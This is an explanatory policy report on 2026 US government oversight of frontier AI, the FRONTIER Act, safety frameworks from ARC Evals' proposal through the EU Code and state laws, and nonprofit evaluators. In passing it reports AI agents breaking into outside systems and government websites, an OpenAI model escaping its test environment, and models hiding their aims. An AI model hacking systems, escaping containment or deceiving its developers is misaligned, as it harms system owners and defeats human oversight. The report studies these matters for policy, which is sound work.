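In July, CNBC reported that the government would also decide who could use certain models early. Anthropic had been choosing the members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models for security work, and OpenAI had been choosing the members of a similar programme, Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeats CNBC's account, based on two people familiar with the matter, that both membership lists would now need explicit government approval. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws.

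A White House official denied this in part, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The denial and the report could both be accurate, because approving a list of customers differs from approving a release. In practice, the difference is small when only the listed customers can use the model. The executive order had described companies and the government selecting partners together. If CNBC's sources are right, the government now has a veto over that selection.

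David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the country would lose the AI race if it were slowed by rules that other countries ignore. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had come out the same day as CNBC's report, and it matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark. Restrictions on American companies do not limit such a model.

The evidence for these three cases is uneven. Congress's researchers confirm that the government forced Anthropic's suspension, while the request to OpenAI rests on a single anonymous source and a leaked memo. The report about customer lists is the weakest, since it relies on anonymous sources and the White House disputes it. The suspension alone shows that the government's dealings with the most capable models in the summer of 2026 were much less voluntary than the framework was on paper. By then, officials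 had also told the US institute to stop publishing, so outsiders had no American test results to help them judge whether the restrictions made sense.

### The accord of 29 September

In September, AI companies disclosed further cases of their agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of AI companies on 29 September, after dismissing warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier in the month.

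The other signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with the US institute in May, was not on the list. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the reports of the internal and external auditors.

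The accord is one page long and has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort. In November, ABC News noted that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. The text leaves room for Congress or regulators to make the steps binding later.

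The companies had already adopted some of the promised measures, and others repeated earlier commitments. The accord adds a clear role for company boards, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not mention. Executives will find it harder to withhold information from a board committee that receives an auditor's report directly. But the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and nothing guarantees that the public will see the report. The reported steps give the US institute no role.

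Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on companies to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive, and argued that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as capabilities. Both points seem fair, but the accord offers little protection when a company's commercial interests conflict with its auditor's recommendations, which is the case that worries critics most.

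### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee federal policy on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), the Force coordinates the work of federal agencies and deals with industry and public groups.

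None of the three named members of the Force runs a scientific agency. Bessent's place on it continues the Treasury's move into AI testing. The Treasury had no obvious claim to this work before 2026, but the June order gave it a leading part in both the framework and the clearinghouse. According to Gizmodo, the *Journal* described the order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at the US institute to report informally to a White House office, which the published account does not name. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, but said Trump had formally established the Force and had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

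Formally, the institute still belongs to the Commerce Department, and the head of NIST still runs it. The informal arrangement matters because it could let White House staff influence a finding without leaving a record. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would have great difficulty finding out because the institute's reports are unpublished.

### The case for secrecy and central control

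The new arrangements have some real advantages. Testing a model's skill at hacking requires knowledge of unpublished flaws and of how foreign states attack, and the NSA has far more of this than NIST does. Criminals could learn from a detailed public report which model to use and for what. Companies may also share more information when the government promises to keep it confidential.

Central control can also be faster. In June, Lutnick wanted assurance that all the relevant agencies had tested GPT-5.6, and a company that must satisfy each of them separately may wait a long time. Someone close to the president can settle disputes between agencies. Some people told ABC News that moving the institute closer to the White House might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it badly needs.

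British experience suggests that a government can have most of these benefits and still publish its test results. The UK institute also sits close to the head of government and works with its country's cybersecurity agency, yet it published detailed findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and an embarrassing account of its own failed test. Closeness to political power puts a testing body's independence at risk, but the decision to stop publishing was separate, and the White House could reverse it without moving any staff.

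The strongest reason for a public civilian body is that outsiders can check its work. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data, and set national standards. Buyers can compare cars, and a manufacturer can challenge a result it thinks is wrong. When a government tests AI models in secret, neither the public nor rival scientists can tell whether the assessment was careful. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also exaggerate a danger to punish a company they dislike, and secrecy would hide both kinds of distortion.

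Some information will have to stay secret whichever body is in charge of testing. That body could reasonably keep the test questions and attack methods classified while publishing the procedure, the overall result and any restriction that follows. This would somewhat reduce officials' freedom to act quietly and companies' control over bad news.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered several ways to write government oversight into law. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. An OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment that week. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one of the sponsors, Erin Houchin, who cites the escape as the kind of incident that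 "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

#### Duties of developers

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a frontier safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need continuing assessment by a government-licensed private organisation. Breaches could cost up to $1 million a day.

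A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and license the assessors. States could no longer impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers.

#### Emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", through a process with two stages. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a cyber weapon.

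The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A provisional order could last at most 45 days.

To continue the suspension, the Secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order. The order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to publish the order, with redactions where necessary, and the company could challenge it in court. Congress would receive a copy of any provisional or final order within three days.

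The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if an official imposed such a restriction any other way.

This would have improved on what happened to Anthropic in June, but perhaps by less than it seems. That suspension lasted weeks, so a similar one might begin and end under a provisional order. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, and courts could not review one until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. The government might also avoid the process by giving a different reason for its action, such as a model's availability to foreign users, and relying on export controls again.

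#### The new office

The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions and does not mention the US institute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to produce several sets of rules, with no new funding and no special authority to hire technical experts. The Secretary of Commerce would fill the post without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries require.

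An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was more generous. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would have formally established the US institute within the Commerce Department, authorised $100 million a year for three years, and allowed higher pay for specialists. That annual sum is ten times the institute's present budget, and would probably do more for the quality of government testing than a new title. But neither version would make the testers independent of the president, because the Secretary of Commerce, who serves at the president's pleasure, would appoint the person in charge.

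Other bills would put the work elsewhere or give it a different legal basis. A House Science Committee text from June would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation under the Commerce Department. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would authorise the existing institute to develop voluntary standards with industry. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a stricter proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. That department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with classified science and dangerous technology.

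None of these had become law by the autumn. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models during tests, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

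## How does one organisation's safety practice become a standard or a law?

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, in which a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to safeguards for each one. A small nonprofit had proposed this practice less than three years before the bill. In between, the idea appeared in a company policy, an international pledge and a European code, and two American states made it law. The framework has changed surprisingly little. The later texts differ much more on whether a company must ever stop and who checks its work.

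### The original proposal

ARC Evals, the team that tested GPT-4 and later became METR, called its idea a responsible scaling policy. "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Much of the thinking came from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. A good policy would cover five things:

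- **Limits:** which test results would show that it is unsafe to go on
- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needs to contain the danger
- **Evaluation:** how the company will catch early warning signs
- **Response:** whether the company will pause if its protections fall behind
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check all this, and how the policy itself may change

In one example, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model's weights. If it could not prevent this misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

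ARC Evals hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on the policy, because if the tests were accurate, development would stop when a dangerous ability appeared and otherwise continue. But ARC Evals admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

It also allowed an exception. A company that thought its rivals were creating unacceptable risks, and had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation, might continue anyway. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

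ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It edited its post in October 2023 to make this clearer, because some readers had worried that the post would seem to present such commitments as a good substitute for regulation. ARC Evals saw the commitments as practice for later regulation, when regulators could borrow the methods and hire people who had used them. It also predicted that outsiders would "seek higher safety standards than developers have imposed on themselves".

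### The first company policy

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The company added a scale of AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level requires stricter precautions than the one below.

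Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which meant succeeding half the time on a set list of tasks. ARC Evals helped develop those tests. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic ruled out treating a model as acceptable merely because a rival's was just as dangerous.

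The company promised to pause training before a model became too capable for its security measures. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any level 3 model. This was probably unavoidable, since nobody had built a level 4 system, but it meant that the strictest part of the policy was not yet written.

ARC Evals had supplied the structure, and Anthropic turned it into thresholds and procedures that its staff could follow. Anthropic kept control of the policy because it wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and could revise the policy through a process it had designed. It hoped from the start that policymakers and other companies would borrow from it. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which replaced the first version that October, Anthropic wrote that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

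### The Seoul commitments

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these three were the only detailed policies among the companies that made a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May. Sixteen companies joined at first, including Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI texts up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, says the governments probably settled the pledge's wording with the companies in the weeks before the May summit.

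*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available as an unofficial copy from AGORA, keeps most of what ARC Evals had proposed. Companies must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable", explain how they chose them, and say what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to assign staff and resources to the work.

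The wording lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company may also withhold commercially sensitive information if it judges that the harm from publishing would be out of proportion to the benefit. No one is responsible for judging whether a company has kept its promises, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

More companies had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, and CSIS counts 20 in total. METR's list from that month includes policies from eight companies. CSIS also cites a tracker in which Project Midas gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. The pledge therefore spread the practice to companies that had never had a framework, but many of them did the minimum or missed the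 deadline.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models four main duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly because the technology was too new for legislators to agree on details, which they left to a Code of Practice. The Code's chapter on safety and security brought the frontier safety framework into European regulation.

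#### Who wrote it

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts in the autumn of 2024 to draft the Code. They chaired four working groups and had the final say over the wording. The chairs responsible for the safety chapter describe their background as a mixture of industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, had just spent months supporting a strict bill in California.

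About 1,000 people took part through plenary sessions, workshops and written comments. The chairs circulated three drafts by March 2025 but missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. The Commission published the final version on 10 July.

The Code is much more demanding than the Seoul text. A signatory must have a framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and proceed with a model only if it judges that the risk stays within that level. ARC Evals' point about accountability became a separate commitment, which requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and checking that the system works. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission study published in October, explains this commitment and includes a detailed checklist, which suggests that companies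 found it hard to apply.

The biggest addition is outside evaluation. The Act lets companies evaluate their own models, but the Code requires an external evaluator unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone suitable. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions weaken the rule, especially the second, because few organisations have the skills and a company could be choosy about who counts as qualified. But neither Anthropic's first policy nor the Seoul text required an outsider to test every new model.

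In August 2025, METR, which invented the practice, published a free sample framework for an imaginary developer (METR, 2025). METR based it mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies.

#### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting of the Code with LobbyControl, a German organisation. It published *Coded for Privileged Access* in April 2025, before the Code was final. The two groups found that the chairs had held workshops only for companies that develop models, and that about half of the companies invited were American. Sources told the groups that the participants who were excluded never received the minutes they had been promised.

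Some 350 other organisations took part in much larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, but one participant said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) also calls the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies were again getting privileged access as drafting ended.

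The complaints also covered the consultants who helped the EU AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, while working on the Code. Insiders described its role as organising meetings and summarising comments, so any influence it had on the text was indirect. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies.

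Companies complained of the opposite. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which is true if one counts only the number of participants. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government's mission to the EU also sent a letter objecting to the Code. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found that European industry generally said both the Act and the Code went too far.

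Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the campaigners' charge, saying that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model developers could attend. A better defence would be that these meetings were necessary, because the developers know how their models work and a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

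It is harder to establish whether access changed the text. The best evidence is that Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for the chairs to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. It also softened several copyright duties into "reasonable efforts". ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament protested in March that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law.

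The timing fits the campaigners' account, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, since the chairs may have had their own reasons for focusing on the most severe dangers. The companies also lost some arguments, including the one over outside evaluation. They seem to have had more success on copyright and discrimination than on catastrophic risks, although one nonprofit representative said they had simply fought harder over copyright. Their strongest source of influence was probably their freedom not to sign, which they would have had without any workshops.

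#### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU AI Act if they offer models in Europe, but they have to show that they comply another way, with less legal certainty. The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the EU AI Office to agree on how to apply the Code.

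The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the powers that began on 2 August 2026. The EU AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct problems, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the office can restrict a model's availability, and gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

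It has few people to do this. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It also relies on companies to report problems. Signatories to the Code have two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its kind. But after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

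The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement. These are early steps, and only a contested case will show how much the Code protects a company that has signed it.

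### California and New York

American states had first tried something stricter. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after strong industry opposition. He then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

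Bommasani and colleagues recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse any bill. Senator Scott Wiener took up most of these recommendations in SB 53, a much milder bill than his earlier SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns.

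Requirements for outside checks proved harder to keep. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor, but they removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to say whether they used outside evaluators. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in much the same way. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, initially included compulsory outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but both were removed.

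New York's law lost the provision closest to ARC Evals' idea of a pause. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul at first wanted to replace nearly all of its text with California's. She and the legislators agreed on a version based on the Californian law, and she signed the bill in December on condition that they pass the changes afterwards. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

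The legislators did win some things that California's law lacks. Companies must describe their safeguards "in detail", report serious incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), and pay for a new state office that supervises them. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the result.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
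| Minimum yearly revenue for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Must publish a framework | In summary at least | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Disclosure only | Disclosure only |
| Must hold back an unsafe model | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No | No |

The difference in thresholds is large. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models were above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher because developers often keep these figures private. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later has a similar threshold and adds a minimum revenue.

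Both state laws let the company decide which safeguards are good enough, but they make its decision more binding. Under New York's law, a developer must carry out the framework it publishes and explain any important change within 30 days. A promise to pause, if the company includes one, therefore has some legal force. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because their lawyers may now see a bold commitment as a liability rather than good publicity.

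### Why the texts resemble one another

CSIS argues that the texts developed together because the same people worked on several of them. It thinks it unlikely that Europe wrote the rules and everybody else copied them, as has happened with data protection. Bengio worked on SB 1047 and then on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. The same few companies commented on all the texts, as did many of the same civil society groups, some of which share funders.

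Companies also had a practical reason to accept the framework, because the leading ones already had one. Oxford researchers cited by CSIS compared the industry's policies with the Code's safety chapter in 2025 and found a great deal of agreement. Anthropic offered legislators its own proposal for a transparency law while the state bills were under discussion. Rules that resemble what large companies already do are easier to pass, and companies need less time to comply with them.

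But this means such rules set a low bar. ARC Evals expected outsiders to demand more than companies had asked of themselves, and legislators have mostly tried to do so and failed. A shutdown requirement failed with SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban on unsafe releases. The main exceptions concern outside checks, in the EU Code and in Illinois, where the legislature approved a bill with compulsory third-party audits by mid-2026. This pattern does not by itself establish regulatory capture, because legislators may also have been cautious about a technology they could not yet measure well.

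The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a taskforce to challenge state AI laws in court, and the FRONTIER Act would limit what states can add. But the Act's yearly audit would restore an outside check that California and New York dropped.

### Three other routes

#### NIST guidelines

NIST can write guidance without a legislature passing a law or companies reaching an agreement. Its staff prepare a draft, invite public comments, and decide what to change. METR also used this route in September 2024, when it commented on NIST AI 800-1, the US institute's draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. The draft covered many of the same topics as a company framework, and METR asked for more guidance on drawing out a model's full abilities and on building safeguards that resist attack.

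Anyone with an email address can comment on a draft, but members of the institute's consortium can also work on drafts and tests in its task groups once they sign a research agreement. NIST keeps control of the final text in both cases, which makes it hard for any one company to block a guideline. But the work depends on the administration's priorities.

#### ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, with one vote each. These bodies send experts from companies, universities and governments, whose employers usually pay for their time. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The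 process commonly takes about three years.

The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and an auditor can certify a company against it. It does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous, so a certified company could still have no equivalent of Anthropic's safety levels.

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies, also work through national delegations, but they give larger countries more weight in the final vote. Once the Commission accepts one of their standards as a "harmonised standard", authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law on the points it covers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) objects that the EU has used such standards for matters like machine safety or chemicals in toys, but never before for fundamental rights.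 Engineers are better placed than most people to judge whether a machine guard is strong enough, but not to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) also describes the committees as "heavily skewed towards the tech industry" and says they meet behind closed doors.

The European committees have also been slow. In 2023 the Commission asked for AI standards by 2025, but the work overran. Partly for this reason, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. These standards are not mainly about frontier models, so the Code of Practice could go ahead without them. But the AI Act treats the Code as a stopgap until harmonised standards for frontier models exist. The dispute over who gets to take part may then start again in committees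 that are much harder for civil society to join.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum is a nonprofit, but its members are the companies whose practices it describes. It publishes short papers on how to carry out parts of a safety framework. One of them, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), covers how to decide when a model's knowledge of biology calls for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards, and draws on discussions among member firms and other biosafety experts.

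This work is useful because the members have run these tests on their own unreleased models, which few outsiders can do. The Forum cannot bind anyone, but its papers may indirectly acquire some legal importance. California requires developers to explain how their frameworks take account of industry best practice, and the EU Code aims to reflect the state of the art. If the companies' own association is the main body writing down best practice, it can influence how demanding those laws are.

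#### How the routes compare

| Route | Who writes the text | Time taken | Openness | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Two governments and the companies | Probably weeks | Private talks, public text | None |
| EU Code | Independent chairs | About ten months | About 1,000 participants, with separate workshops for developers | A voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
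| State laws | Legislators and governors | Nine months in New York | Public bills, private final bargaining | Binding, with penalties |
| NIST guidelines | NIST staff | Several months or more per document | Anyone can comment | None |
| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC | Delegates of national bodies, many from industry | About three years | Access through national bodies | Voluntary, but harmonised standards carry a presumption of compliance in the EU |
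| Frontier Model Forum | Staff and member companies | Set by the members | Private discussions, public papers | None |

The differences in speed come from how the wording is decided, not from the number of participants. The EU Code had about a thousand participants and took ten months, because the chairs could decide on the wording after hearing everyone. ISO committees are far smaller, but their members have to reach agreement and then vote. Giving a few independent experts the final say may be the best compromise for a technology that changes every few months, provided that everyone can see whom those experts met and what they changed afterwards. The Commission did much better at giving experts the final say than at making their meetings and changes visible.

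## What do nonprofit research institutes do for governments?

Governments often turn to nonprofit research institutes to design the tests that a testing standard calls for, write the software to run them and explain the results to officials. A standard is of little use without this work, and these governments have too few experts to do it themselves. The British government turned to nonprofit institutes from the start.

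### The Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023

In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to take the job. The department's new Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Safety Institute, had until November to prepare demonstrations of AI's dangers for the Bletchley Park summit. It announced its first partners on 7 September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) and had 11 by its second progress report on 30 October.

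Seven of the partners were research or advocacy groups:

- **ARC Evals** (now METR) was to assess risks "just beyond the frontier", meaning those of models slightly more capable than existing ones.
- **Redwood Research**, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, and **RAND** were to help with the same work.
- **Apollo Research** studied how people might lose control of AI, for example because a model hides its real aims from its developers.
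- **The Center for AI Safety** was to help the Taskforce work with the wider scientific community.
- **The Collective Intelligence Project** lent the Taskforce its two co-founders to design tests of models' effects on society.
- **OpenMined** worked on software that would let governments and research organisations do safety research together.

The other four were companies. Trail of Bits is an American cybersecurity firm, Faculty and Advai are British AI firms, and Gryphon Scientific was an American consultancy on biological risks. The progress reports give no prices or terms for any of the 11 partnerships, so it is unclear how much each organisation did.

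Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, wrote in October that its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to work for the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote. By then its researchers had 150 years of combined experience, up from three in June. The measure is crude because it counts 15 beginners with a year each the same as one researcher with 15 years, but the team had clearly grown fast. Nonprofits supplied some of the recruits as well as partnerships. Researchers came from Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, and ARC's Paul Christiano joined the advisory board.

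### Methods and software

Nonprofits have often invented measurements before any government asked for them. RAND's five levels of security for model weights and ARC's tests of self-replication both began this way. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works on biological threats, wrote its Virology Capabilities Test before the European Commission hired it. SecureBio will fit the test into the Commission's assessments and compare models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). Officials could learn very little from a score of 40% on a hard virology test without that comparison.

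Two testers can also get different scores from the same model on the same test because they set it up differently and didn't record how. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI, designed a common format for recording results. The US institute has adopted it, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) by Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations. The charity gave the coalition $63,000 to build a public dashboard on top of the format, which could make results comparable across the whole field.

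Governments and nonprofits share testing software with each other. The UK institute wrote Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and then started a library of ready-made tests for it with Canada's Vector Institute and a team at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. Arcadia Impact now manages the library and reviews contributions from volunteers, according to *Inspect Evals*, the library's fundraising page on Manifund. METR has released Hawk, its own system for running very large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Free software of this kind saves each institute from building its own, and outsiders can check the code for mistakes.

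### Evaluations under contract

Governments publish more about their contracts than about their partnerships, so the amounts are easier to trace.

#### The United Kingdom

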